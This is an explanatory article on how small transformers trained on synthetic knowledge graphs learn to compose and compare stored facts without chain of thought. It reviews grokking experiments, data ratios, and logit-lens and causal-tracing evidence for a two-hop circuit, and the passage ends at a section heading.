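# How transformers learn to compose and compare facts stored in their weights, and why only comparison extends to new facts

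## What does it mean for a model to combine stored facts without writing out the steps?

Implicit reasoning in a language model means combining facts or rules within a single run of the network, without writing out the intermediate steps. For example, when asked when Barack Obama's wife was born, a model can write that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, then give the year. This is explicit reasoning, better known as chain of thought. The model can also give "1964" as its next word. Unless the training text already contained the answer to that exact question, the network must then have combined the two facts before starting its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction.

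*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments much later work builds on, points out that a model cannot write out steps during pre-training, the long first phase in which it acquires its core abilities. If it also cannot combine facts silently, it has to store their consequences separately. For a person with twenty recorded facts, each leading to a person or place with twenty facts of its own, that means storing 400 two-step facts. Separate storage also makes corrections incomplete. If a model had the wrong birth year for Michelle and an engineer fixed it, the birth year stored separately for "Barack's wife" would stay wrong.

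### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model can get a fact from its prompt or from its weights. The prompt is the text that the user supplies with the question. The weights are the network's internal numbers, which training adjusts and which stay fixed when people use the model. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls what the weights hold parametric knowledge. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the model continues "Michelle was born in" with "1964", rather than adding the fact to a table inside the network.

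*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites earlier work in which models failed to combine facts stored in their weights but could combine facts given in the prompt. When the prompt contains both sentences about Barack and Michelle, the network can match the name "Michelle" in one to the same name in the other. Without those sentences, it has only "Barack", "wife" and "born", and has to supply "Michelle" itself.

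### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer works on tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. In the experiments on stored facts, Wang and colleagues instead gave each entity and each relation its own token. The sentence "Barack's wife was born in 1964" then becomes four tokens, for Barack, *wife*, *born in* and 1964, and the network has to predict the fourth from the first three.

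Each token occupies a position, and at each position the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in Wang and colleagues' models). At the start the vector represents little more than the token itself. A stack of layers then updates it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the update for decoder-only models, the type to which the GPT models belong. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer makes two additions to the vector x:

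x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

The attention block moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weighted sum using only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. So the vector at *wife* can contain information about Barack, but it can't reflect the later words that ask for the birth year.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time and resembles a memory. Its first matrix of weights tests the vector for many patterns. Its second matrix holds a list of numbers for each pattern, and the block adds each list to the vector in proportion to how strongly its pattern matched. In an idealised example from *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), once the vector represents Michael Jordan, the feed-forward weights add the fact that he plays basketball. In the same idealised way, attention could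 bring "Barack" to the position of *wife*, and a feed-forward block could then add "Michelle".

After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is selected using those probabilities. One run from the first layer to the last is called a forward pass. Implicit reasoning has to finish within a single forward pass, while chain of thought uses many, because each token the model writes is added to the input for the next pass.

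One detail of this design will matter a great deal: each layer has its own weights. Vaswani and colleagues point out that a feed-forward block applies the same weights at every position, but that the weights differ from layer to layer. The layers also run once each, in a fixed order. A network with L layers computes

F_L(… F_2(F_1(X)) …)

where X stands for the vectors at all positions and F_1 to F_L for the layers. Layer 6 receives whatever layer 2 added to the vectors, but it has no access to layer 2's weights, and layer 2 does not run again. Looped transformers, like those that Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues train in *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), do apply the same layers several times. Ordinary ones do not.

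### Composition and comparison

Wang and colleagues write a single stored fact, or atomic fact, as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack, wife, Michelle) or (Michelle, born in, 1964). An inferred fact follows from two atomic facts by a rule. For example, these two triples imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. They compare atomic and inferred facts to the axioms and theorems of a formal system. The model is trained on atomic facts and some inferred ones, all written as plain sequences of tokens. The training data doesn't state the rule, so the model can only learn it from these examples.

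The rule in this example is composition:

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) together imply (h, r₁, r₂, t).

Here h is the head entity (Barack), b is the bridge entity (Michelle), and t is the tail entity (1964). Researchers call each lookup a hop and a question like this one a two-hop question. The bridge entity appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the model needs it to look up the second fact.

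Comparison takes two entities and one attribute. From (Michelle, age, 62) and (Barack, age, 65) it follows that Michelle is the younger. In general,

(e₁, a, v₁) and (e₂, a, v₂), with v₁ < v₂, together imply (a, e₁, e₂, a<),

where a is the attribute, v₁ and v₂ are its values for the two entities, and a< is the label for "smaller", which for age is "younger". Two more rules of the same form cover equal values ("contemporary") and larger ones ("older"). A comparison question names both people, so there is no hidden entity to find.

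### Where the question came from

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023), Press and colleagues named the compositionality gap. Of the questions for which a model gets both hops right on their own, the gap is the fraction for which it gets the combined question wrong. If a model passes both hops in 100 cases and fails the combined question in 40 of them, the gap is 40 per cent. Cases where the model lacks one of the facts do not count. Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, as Khandelwal and Pavlick recount in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), and the models kept failing questions whose separate hops they could answer. The gap was no smaller in larger GPT-3 models. Newer models do better on two-hop questions. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*,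 Greenblatt (2026) measured an accuracy of 60 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, against 9.7 per cent for GPT-4.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar failure in comparison. They trained models on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then trained them further on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. A model could give everyone's birth month with perfect accuracy and still fail to tell whether the month was even-numbered. When an attribute had 100 possible values, the models compared two people barely better than by guessing, even with 2.5 million training examples. They succeeded only if they learned to write the attributes down first. GPT-4 had the same weakness, and in May 2024 it still failed on questions such as whether Donald Trump was born earlier than Nancy Pelosi. Yet it could tell, without writing out the sum, whether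 two small numbers in the prompt added up to an even number. Allen-Zhu and Li considered the weakness inherent in language models of this kind.

There was some reason to wonder whether the models had trained for long enough. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic. One table was division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network. They trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the rest. Within 1,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), it got almost all the training equations right. It showed very little sign of generalising to the test equations before 100,000 steps, and its accuracy on them came close to perfect only near a million. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation grokking. Anyone who had stopped at 10,000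 steps, ten times as many as the training equations required, would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The wait was also longer when the network had less data. On a different table, with 25 to 30 per cent of the equations used for training, removing one per cent of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent.

Researchers describe what changes inside a network as it trains in terms of circuits. A circuit is the set of internal states and connections that carries out a particular computation, and one network can contain several circuits for the same question. One might use a memorised association to go directly from Barack, *wife* and *born in* to 1964. Another might retrieve Michelle and then her birth year. Both give the same answer to a question from the training data, so it takes a new question to tell them apart.

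### Facts that training combines and facts that it only states

Wang and colleagues trained their transformers from scratch on invented facts, so they could control exactly what each model saw. They first split the atomic facts into two groups. Training included every atomic fact, but only inferred facts built from the first group. Atomic facts in that group are called in-distribution (ID) facts, and the others, which appear in training only on their own, are called out-of-distribution (OOD) facts.

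Barack and Michelle can illustrate both ID and OOD questions. Suppose the training data contain "Malia's mother was born in 1964" and "Barack's wife comes from Chicago". The first sentence uses Michelle's birth year as its second hop, and the second uses Barack's marriage as its first hop, so both of these atomic facts are ID facts. If the training data leave out "Barack's wife was born in 1964", asking when Barack's wife was born is an ID test question, because the combination is new but each fact has already been used in another combination. If no combined sentence in the training data uses either fact, the same question is OOD, however often the data state the two facts separately.

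An out-of-distribution (OOD) fact here is in the training data, and the model can reproduce it, although the term usually describes material unlike anything in that data. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes such facts as "seen only in isolation". Similarly, the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's test had trained on the biographies of the people they were tested on, but on no comparison or classification question about them.

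A model that answers ID questions has learned the rule, at least for facts it has practised on. To answer OOD questions, it must apply the rule to any stored fact, however that fact was used in training. Wang and colleagues call this ability systematicity. They found that a transformer trained far beyond the point where it fits its data answers ID questions in both composition and comparison, but OOD questions only in comparison.

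Composition and comparison seem alike, since each requires two stored facts and some reasoning over them. Yet the model fails to compose OOD facts, even though it gives each one correctly when asked for it alone and applies the rule of composition to ID facts with almost perfect accuracy. OOD facts are not unusable in general, because a network of the same design, trained in the same way, can compare them without trouble.

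## How are the experiments built, and what did they find?

### The composition data

Wang and colleagues start from a random knowledge graph, a network whose points are entities and whose arrows are atomic facts. The main version has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. For each entity, they pick 20 different relations at random and point each one at another random entity. An entity such as Barack would have 20 facts, perhaps including one for *wife* and one for *employer*, and none for the other 180 relations. No relation occurs twice for the same subject, so every lookup and every two-hop question has exactly one answer.

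The graph holds 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 atomic facts. A random 5 per cent become OOD facts and the rest become ID facts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the dataset the same way in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* and reported 38,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts.

Under the composition rule, each inferred fact follows from a chain of two atomic facts. Any of the 40,000 atomic facts can be the first hop. Its object b is the subject of 20 facts, any of which can be the second hop, so there are 40,000 × 20 = 800,000 two-hop chains.

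Each hop of a chain has a 95 per cent chance of being an ID fact. Either hop can be an ID fact or not, so there are four kinds of chain. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), which extends this dataset, labels each kind with two letters, one for each hop, in order.

| Label | First hop | Second hop | Expected number | Use in the original experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | ID | ID | 722,000 | Training and ID test |
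| IO | ID | OOD | 38,000 | None |
| OI | OOD | ID | 38,000 | None |
| OO | OOD | OOD | 2,000 | OOD test |

The original OOD test therefore uses only questions in which both facts are OOD. A wrong answer doesn't show which hop failed.

Training uses a random portion of the II chains. The size of that portion sets the inferred-to-atomic ratio,

φ = (number of inferred facts in training) / (number of ID facts).

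In the main experiment φ is 7.2, so there are 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 training chains, or about 38 per cent of all II chains. On average, training uses each ID fact about seven times as a first hop and about seven times as a second hop. φ cannot go much above 19, because an ID fact that leads to b can be the first hop of only as many II chains as b has ID facts, and about 19 of b's 20 facts are ID. Dividing the 722,000 II chains by the 38,000 ID facts gives the same limit. Adding entities does not change this limit, because the numbers of chains and facts grow in proportion.

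### The comparison data

For the comparison task, Wang and colleagues use 1,000 entities, 20 attributes and 20 ordered values. Every entity has a random value for every attribute, which makes 20,000 atomic facts. They split these 90 to 10, into 18,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts.

Each value is a separate token, and nothing in the token indicates that 62 is less than 65. The network also has to learn the order of the 20 values from the training comparisons.

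There are far more possible comparisons than possible chains. Each attribute has about 900 ID facts, and any two of them, in either order, make a question. The 20 attributes together give roughly 16 million questions. At φ = 7.2, training includes 129,600 of them, or 0.8 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for composition at the same ratio.

The accuracy a model can reach by guessing also differs between the two tasks. A random guess at a composition question is right once in 2,000 times. Comparison questions have only three possible labels, and two random values are equal one time in 20, so a model that always answered "younger" would be right 47.5 per cent of the time. A comparison score counts as success only if it is well above that level.

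### The model and its training

The network is a decoder-only transformer with the same design as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It has 8 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which are separate attention computations that run in parallel.

For an atomic fact, the network has to predict the object from the subject and the relation. For an inferred fact, it has to predict the tail entity t from the head entity h and the relations r₁ and r₂, and the training loss is

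−log p(t | h, r₁, r₂),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The loss is near zero when the network is almost certain of t and grows as that probability falls. Only the last token counts. The network gets no reward for guessing which relation comes next, and for a two-hop question nothing in the loss mentions the bridge entity.

Wang and colleagues train the model with AdamW, a standard method that sets the size of each weight's adjustment from that weight's recent history. AdamW also applies weight decay, set here to 0.1, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. Weight decay continues even when the loss is close to zero and the training examples lead to almost no further correction. The learning rate, which scales all the adjustments, is 0.0001 after a warm-up of 2,000 steps. At φ = 7.2 the training set has 313,600 examples (40,000 atomic facts and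 273,600 chains). Each step uses 512 examples, so one pass through the set takes about 610 steps.

### The learning curves

In the composition run, the model got more than 99 per cent of the training examples right by about step 14,000, after roughly 23 passes through the data. Until then, its accuracy on II questions left out of training had never exceeded 9.2 per cent.

Wang and colleagues kept training the model on the same data. ID accuracy continued to rise and came close to 100 per cent after about 50 times as many steps as the model had needed to fit the training data. That is roughly 700,000 steps, or more than 1,100 passes through examples the model already answered correctly.

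OOD accuracy stayed at zero, even when training was extended to 2 million steps. Missing knowledge can't explain this. The model gave more than 99 per cent of the 40,000 atomic facts correctly, so it made fewer than 400 errors. Even if all of those errors were on OOD facts, it would still have had more than 1,600 of the 2,000 OOD facts right.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in a separate set of two-hop experiments. The training data always included every fact as a one-hop question. Without chain of thought, the models could answer new two-hop questions when only those specific questions had been left out of training. They could not answer any for which some component of the first or second hop had been systematically left out of the two-hop training questions. This is a finer test than the original, which kept OOD facts out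 of two-hop training questions altogether.

In the comparison run, also at φ = 7.2, the model fitted its training data early and became reliable on new questions only after much longer training, much as in the composition run. But this time accuracy rose on OOD questions as well as ID ones.

These curves have no error bars. *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the NeurIPS 2024 version of the work, states that the runs were not repeated extensively with different random seeds, though early checks suggested that the results were robust. This matters more for the exact step counts than for the main contrast, because a gap between zero and near-perfect accuracy is hard to attribute to an unlucky seed, and OOD composition accuracy stayed at zero in every variation of the ordinary model tested.

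### What makes the wait longer or shorter

The ratio φ has the largest effect. Wang and colleagues trained models on composition at six ratios, 3.6, 5.4, 7.2, 9.0, 12.6 and 18.0, always with 2,000 entities. At every ratio the model fitted the training data within 25,000 steps, and ID accuracy rose sooner at higher ratios. At φ = 18, ID accuracy reached 96.7 per cent before the model had finished fitting the training data. At that ratio, the training set contains 684,000 of the 722,000 II chains. OOD accuracy was zero at all six ratios. On the comparison task, higher ratios also led to faster generalisation, over the range from 3.6 to 12.6.

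*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) describes a similar test on different data, with models trained to predict every token of a sentence. Doubling the two-hop sentences from two to four per atomic fact raised the ID accuracy of an ordinary transformer from 4 to 30 per cent. Its OOD accuracy was 0.00 both times, so more practice with some facts evidently did not help it compose the others.

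Larger models needed fewer training steps but otherwise behaved like the small one. Wang and colleagues compared their 8-layer network with a 24-layer network that uses vectors of 1,024 numbers and a 36-layer network that uses vectors of 1,280, at ratios of 5.4, 9.0 and 18.0. None of them composed OOD facts. The published curves for this comparison end at about 30,000 steps, compared with 2 million for the small model, so they are good evidence that size alone does not quickly produce OOD composition but weaker evidence about what a large model would do after very long training.

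Weight decay also changes the speed. Of the three settings they tried at φ = 9.0, the strongest (0.3) led to the fastest generalisation and the weakest (0.03) to the slowest. This fits a rough calculation by Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*. Once a network has memorised its training set, they argue, weight decay is the only force still moving the weights. If generalisation arrives when the weights have shrunk from an overall size w₀ to some smaller size w*, the time it takes is about

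t ≈ ln(w₀ / w*) / γ,

where γ is the rate of decay. Doubling the decay would then halve the wait. Real training is less tidy than this, but the direction is the one that the experiments show.

In the last variation, Wang and colleagues replaced each entity's single token with a first and a last name, drawn from two lists of equal length, at φ = 12.6. This is more realistic, since language models usually split a name into several tokens and many people share a first name. In the hardest version, each list had only 50 names, so an average of 40 entities shared each one. The model took longer to generalise when more entities shared a name. It eventually generalised to ID questions in every version, but never to OOD questions.

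### Is it the amount of data or its mix?

With the number of entities fixed, a higher ratio φ also means a larger training set, which grows from 176,800 examples at φ = 3.6 to 724,000 at φ = 18. The model may therefore have generalised sooner simply because it had more data. Earlier explanations of grokking had attributed faster generalisation to the amount of data.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes how a network can fit its training data with either a memorising circuit or a generalising circuit. Weight decay favours whichever circuit needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Each new example adds to what the memorising circuit has to store, while the generalising circuit already gives the right answer and needs no extra weight. The memorising circuit therefore needs smaller weights when the dataset is very small,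 and the two circuits need equal weights at some larger, critical dataset size. Well above this size, the network first memorises, because that is quicker to learn, and then moves over to the generalising circuit.

Varma and colleagues used the theory to find two effects that nobody had reported. When they took a network that had already generalised and continued training it on a dataset well below the critical size, it went back to memorising. When they trained networks on datasets near the critical size, the late rise in test accuracy could stop partway, at 83 per cent in one example. According to the theory, stronger weight decay may shorten the wait for generalisation but should not change the critical size, so the weight-decay results for composition do not contradict it.

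Zhu and colleagues use the same term for something slightly different. Their critical data size is the smallest number of examples that is enough for generalisation:

CDS(D, M) = min { n : E[Acc(M)] ≥ ε }

Here D is the distribution that the examples come from, M is the model, E[Acc(M)] is its expected test accuracy after training on n examples, and ε is the accuracy at which it eventually levels off. The test case was addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible equations. With 1,000 or 1,500 training equations, a one-layer transformer never reached 50 per cent test accuracy. Near the critical size, it memorised its training equations within 500 steps and got every test equation right by about step 3,500. With more data, it got every test equation right by about step 500, so there was no longer a delay between memorising and generalising.

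The threshold was less sharp on real text. When Zhu and colleagues trained models to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy improved gradually as the data grew. Larger models also needed more reviews to do well. Wang and colleagues found a different effect of model size, but the two results are hard to compare because Zhu and colleagues had made the starting weights ten times larger to induce grokking on this task.

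More recent work also finds that data has the largest effect. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a formula to the timing of grokking in small networks without attention, trained on modular arithmetic. According to the formula, doubling the data cuts the wait before grokking by about 75 per cent, while doubling the network's width cuts it by only about 17 per cent. The paper acknowledges that it is not known whether these numbers hold for transformers.

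To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the ratio φ, Wang and colleagues held φ at 9.0 and changed the number of entities. With 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 entities, the training sets had 382,000, 955,000 and 1.91 million examples. ID accuracy lagged training accuracy by about the same number of passes through the data in all three runs, and OOD accuracy was zero in all three. They found the same pattern at other ratios and concluded that the critical factor is the distribution of the data rather than its size.

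The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The run with 5,000 entities at φ = 9 had more training examples than the run with 2,000 entities at φ = 18, yet it showed the usual delay, while the smaller run showed hardly any. The total number of examples therefore cannot by itself determine the speed of generalisation.

But probably neither group of earlier researchers held such a theory. Zhu and colleagues define their threshold for a given distribution and model, and a graph with five times as many entities is a new distribution. The efficiency argument relies on the generalising circuit needing no extra resources for new examples. That holds for modular addition, where one procedure covers every equation, but not when new examples bring new entities, because the facts about those entities are random and any circuit has to store them. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 entities multiplies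 both the facts and the chains by five. The resources each circuit needs should then rise about fivefold, and so should the critical size. Relative to the number of atomic facts, both are unchanged, so one would expect a constant delay.

So the size experiment rules out a fixed number of examples that would work for any set of facts. A particular set of facts could still have a critical size, and the runs with 2,000 entities and a rising φ seem to illustrate this. The experiment did not test for a threshold directly, since all three models generalised at φ = 9.

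It also doesn't separate the effect of the ratio from that of coverage, the share of all possible II chains that training includes. Every entity has 20 facts, so coverage is always φ divided by 19, however many entities there are. The comparison task works at 0.8 per cent coverage, which suggests that high coverage is not a general requirement. Testing this for composition would require changing the number of facts per entity. With 40 facts instead of 20, the same φ would mean half the coverage.

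Some later authors have treated φ as having a threshold. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) defines a minimum ratio that a given model needs before it can generalise, and applies it to each relation separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) puts the threshold in the original experiments at about 5.4. Wang and colleagues describe only a difference in speed, and a run of limited length can't show whether a ratio is too low or needs more training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, ID accuracy rose to 30 per cent with four two-hop sentences per fact. This is also some evidence against a sharp cut-off at 5.4, though the data and the training loss were different.

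Whether or not there is a threshold, real collections of facts may have much lower ratios than these. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites a ratio of about 0.5 for the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions drawn from Wikipedia. The lowest ratio that Wang and colleagues tried was 3.6.

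## How does the trained model answer a two-hop question, and why does it learn to?

High accuracy on new II questions suggests that a model chains two lookups, but it doesn't show where in the network each lookup happens or what changed during the long wait. To find out, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens and causal tracing to copies of the composition model from successive points in training. They used 300 two-hop questions drawn at random from the model's training data, which had 2,000 entities and φ = 9.0.

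Both methods work on hidden states, the vectors at each position after each layer. The question "Barack's wife was born in" has the tokens *Barack*, *wife* and *born in*, and S[5, *wife*] is the vector at the position of *wife* after layer 5. Layer 0 means the input to the first layer. The model predicts the answer from S[8, *born in*], the vector at the last position after the last layer.

### Reading a state with the logit lens

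To make a prediction, the network rescales its final vector and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score, or logit, per token. The logit lens applies the same two steps to a vector from an earlier layer:

scores = W · Norm(S[5, *wife*])

If "Michelle" gets the highest score, researchers read the state as "Michelle". To track a token that isn't at the top, Wang and colleagues average its reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/10 for tenth) over the questions.

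The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens treats the intermediate vector as if it were already in the output layer's input format. A low score for Michelle can therefore mean that the information is missing or that it is in another format. A high score shows that "Michelle" can be recovered from the vector, but not that later layers use it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found such unused information in language models. For 23 to 42 per cent of the questions a model got wrong, depending on the model, the right answer was still readable with the logit lens. For this reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped transformers, pairs the lens with experiments that alter the states.

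### Swapping a state with causal tracing

Causal tracing is an experiment of that kind. To test whether S[5, *wife*] matters for the answer, Wang and colleagues would proceed as follows.

1. In the normal run, they give the model "Barack's wife was born in" and record all its hidden states. The answer is 1964.
2. In the perturbed run, they replace the token at the position they are studying with another of the same kind, choosing one that changes the answer. With *mother* in place of *wife*, the answer becomes 1942. They record the states again.
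3. In the intervention, they run the original question once more, but overwrite S[5, *wife*] with the vector from the same place in the perturbed run. The remaining layers then compute an answer from this mixture, and the experimenters check whether it is still 1964.

The causal strength of the connection is the share of questions for which the swap changes the result:

causal strength = (questions whose top token changes) / (questions tested)

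If the answer changed for 240 of the 300 questions, the strength would be 0.8. The target can be the final answer or another hidden state, whose top token the experimenters read with the logit lens.

Attention in the first five layers can copy information from the position of *wife* to the position of *born in*, and the swap doesn't change anything already copied. If the answer still changes, it must depend on information that layers 6 to 8 read from the position of *wife*.

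Earlier researchers sometimes perturbed a run by adding random noise to the input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing tokens instead. It reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input put a model in conditions unlike those in its training, which could make the results unreliable.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that inserting altered states into a normal run tests which states are necessary for the answer. To test which states are sufficient, one inserts states from the normal run into a run of the altered question and checks whether the original answer comes back. Wang and colleagues tested only necessity. Their measure also counts any change of answer, whether to 1942 or to something senseless. A high causal strength for S[5, *wife*] therefore shows that the answer depends on that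 vector, but not that the vector stands for Michelle. The logit lens provides evidence for the latter, so the two methods are more convincing together than either is alone.

### The composition circuit

Wang and colleagues found that the states in layers 0, 5 and 8 were enough to describe how the trained model composes facts. With three positions, that makes nine states, which they then reduced. The final states at Barack and *wife* cannot affect the prediction, because no layer remains to move their content to the last position. Swapping S[5, Barack] had little effect on the answer, so they dropped that state too. They also found that S[5, *born in*] did not change when they altered Barack or *wife*, which removed two more connections. Six states and five connections were left:

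Barack + *wife* → Michelle, at S[5, *wife*]

*born in* → *born in*, at S[5, *born in*]

Michelle + *born in* → 1964, at S[8, *born in*]

In the lower layers, up to layer 5, the network looks up the first fact at the position of *wife* and stores the bridge entity, Michelle, there. At the position of *born in*, the same layers do little more than carry the relation forward, because the network cannot look up the birth year until it has retrieved the bridge entity. In the upper layers, from 5 to 8, the network combines Michelle with *born in* and retrieves 1964.

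The second lookup has to come after the first, so the two happen in different layers, each with its own weights. The network therefore has to store a fact twice to use it sometimes as the first hop and sometimes as the second.

The diagram is a simplification. The test for whether S[5, *born in*] depends on Barack uses only the top token, which could stay the same even if less prominent information in the vector changed. Wang and colleagues pruned weak connections as well as absent ones.

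### What changes during grokking

Wang and colleagues treat grokking as beginning once the model has fitted its training data. At that point "Michelle" can already be read from S[5, *wife*], and this remains true for the rest of training. But at first, swapping that state hardly ever changes the answer. As training continues, S[5, *wife*] has a steadily stronger causal effect on the answer, and the second relation becomes steadily easier to read from S[5, *born in*].

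The network retrieves Michelle early, without using her, because "Barack, *wife*" is also a complete question about an atomic fact, and its answer is Michelle. As Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at *wife* is the same whether or not another relation follows. A network that has learned the atomic fact will have Michelle at this position in every two-hop question that begins with the same two tokens, so finding her there at the start of grokking is not evidence of two-hop reasoning.

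A variation on the main experiment gives better evidence from reading hidden states alone. Wang and colleagues gave each entity a first and a last name, then trained a simple classifier to recover the bridge entity's last name from layer 5 at the first relation's position. The classifier improved during grokking until it was perfect. Recalling atomic facts does not require the last name at that position, since the model can output the first name there and work out the last name one step later. In a two-hop question, though, the second relation comes next, and up to 40 entities share a first name, so the model needs the full name before it can look up the second fact. During grokking, it begins to store the full name at the first relation's position.

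From these changes, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model at first mostly memorises, going directly from Barack, *wife* and *born in* to 1964, and that it gradually forms the second hop in its upper layers. All 300 of their test questions came from the training data, so the model had the right answers to them from the start. The growing causal strength therefore means that the network changes how it answers questions it already gets right. (He and colleagues, working with looped transformers, argue that the path is there before grokking and that grokking only brings more facts into it.)

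Low causal strength at the start is weaker evidence than high causal strength at the end. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this kind of swap measures the effect that passes through the swapped component alone plus an interaction that depends on what the rest of the network is doing at the same time. When two components can each supply the answer, removing one changes little, so both can look unimportant. GPT-2, for example, has attention heads that score low in such tests but take over when other heads stop working.

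A memorised answer could mask a partly formed second hop in the same way. As long as the direct association still produces 1964, replacing Michelle with someone else has no visible effect, even if the upper layers have begun to use her. This can't be the full explanation, because a well-developed second hop would also have answered new questions, and in the main run, at φ = 7.2, accuracy on new questions stayed at or below 9.2 per cent until the model had fitted its training data. But the second hop may well have started to form somewhat earlier than the causal strengths suggest.

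### Moving the bridge into another question

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the criteria for strong evidence of a circuit: inserting the right states restores the behaviour, removing them destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The original study mainly covers the second. Ye and colleagues added a test closer to the first. They rebuilt the composition data with the same numbers of entities and facts and the same ratio of 7.2, and trained the same 8-layer design for up to three weeks.

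Ye and colleagues' test copies a hidden state from one question into another that has a different bridge entity. For example, the source question might be "Barack's wife was born in" (1964) and the target "Malia's father comes from" (Honolulu). They replace the vector at *father* in the target with the vector at *wife* in the source. If the copied vector represents Michelle, and if the upper layers can apply any relation to her, the answer should change to Chicago, where Michelle comes from. Chicago answers neither original question, so a memorised association with either one cannot produce it. They count a trial as successful only if the model gives exactly the predicted answer.

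While the model was still memorising, the test almost never succeeded at any layer or position. Once the model could answer new two-hop questions, the test succeeded mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation. This matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. It also removes the doubt about what the vector means, because the upper layers treat it as Michelle even in a question with a different bridge entity.

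Training in the experiment also had three stages. The model first memorises its training data. It then learns to answer new II questions, which is the late rise in accuracy that the original study reported. Much later, it learns to answer OI questions, in which the first fact is OOD and the second is ID. The original study's OOD test could not have detected this last stage, because it used only questions with two OOD facts. The model never learns to answer questions whose second fact is OOD.

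Ye and colleagues compared these stages with how often they could read the bridge entity from layer 5 at the first relation's position. They tried the ordinary logit lens, and also a version in which they put the vector into a random question, let the remaining layers process it, and read the result. The success rates, in per cent, were these:

| Stage | ID first hop, read directly | ID first hop, after remaining layers | OOD first hop, read directly | OOD first hop, after remaining layers |
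|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 92.1 | 97.1 | 67.7 | 83.7 |
| Answering new II questions | 98.8 | 99.9 | 81.3 | 98.6 |
| Answering OI questions | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 |

The bridge was readable in 92.1 per cent of cases at a stage when the model could not yet use it. This is the clearest demonstration that a state can be readable without being used in the computation. Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that readability is unrelated to the emergence of reasoning, but their figures for OOD facts are less clear. With direct reading, 98.8 per cent of ID bridges were readable in the middle stage but still only 81.3 per cent of OOD ones, and the gap closed as the model learned to answer OI questions.

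### Do all routes to Michelle lead to the same vector?

A model can reach Michelle as Barack's wife or as Malia's mother. If the two routes left very different vectors behind, the upper layers would have to learn Michelle's birth year separately for each. If the vectors were nearly the same, one stored fact would do for both. Ye and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each bridge entity b, they took the vectors v₁ to v_n from different questions that pass through b, using ID first hops, and computed

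cohesion(b) = average of cos(v_i, c), where c is the mean of v₁ to v_n.

Averaged over all entities, cohesion rose together with accuracy on new II questions. A second score, which compares vectors from OOD first hops with the same mean c, began to rise later, together with accuracy on OI questions. In pictures of a single entity's vectors, the points are scattered while the model memorises, then the ID points cluster, and finally the OOD points join them.

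Tight clusters alone were not enough. When Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same data, cohesion levelled off early while accuracy on II questions kept rising. Three-hop questions gave a similar result. The model had formed a consistent vector for each bridge entity but still had to learn to use it. In the small model on two-hop questions, the vectors formed at about the same time as the model learned to use them, which made the clustering look like a complete explanation.

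They call clustering necessary but not sufficient. There is good evidence that it isn't sufficient. The evidence that it's necessary consists of curves that rise together, and of runs with more OOD facts, in which the OOD vectors failed to join the clusters and the model failed on OI questions. Nobody broke up the clusters in a trained model to see whether its answers got worse. Still, it would be surprising if clustering didn't matter, because the transplant between questions works only if the upper layers can use a vector for Michelle regardless of which question it came from.

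### Learning to compose without the atomic facts

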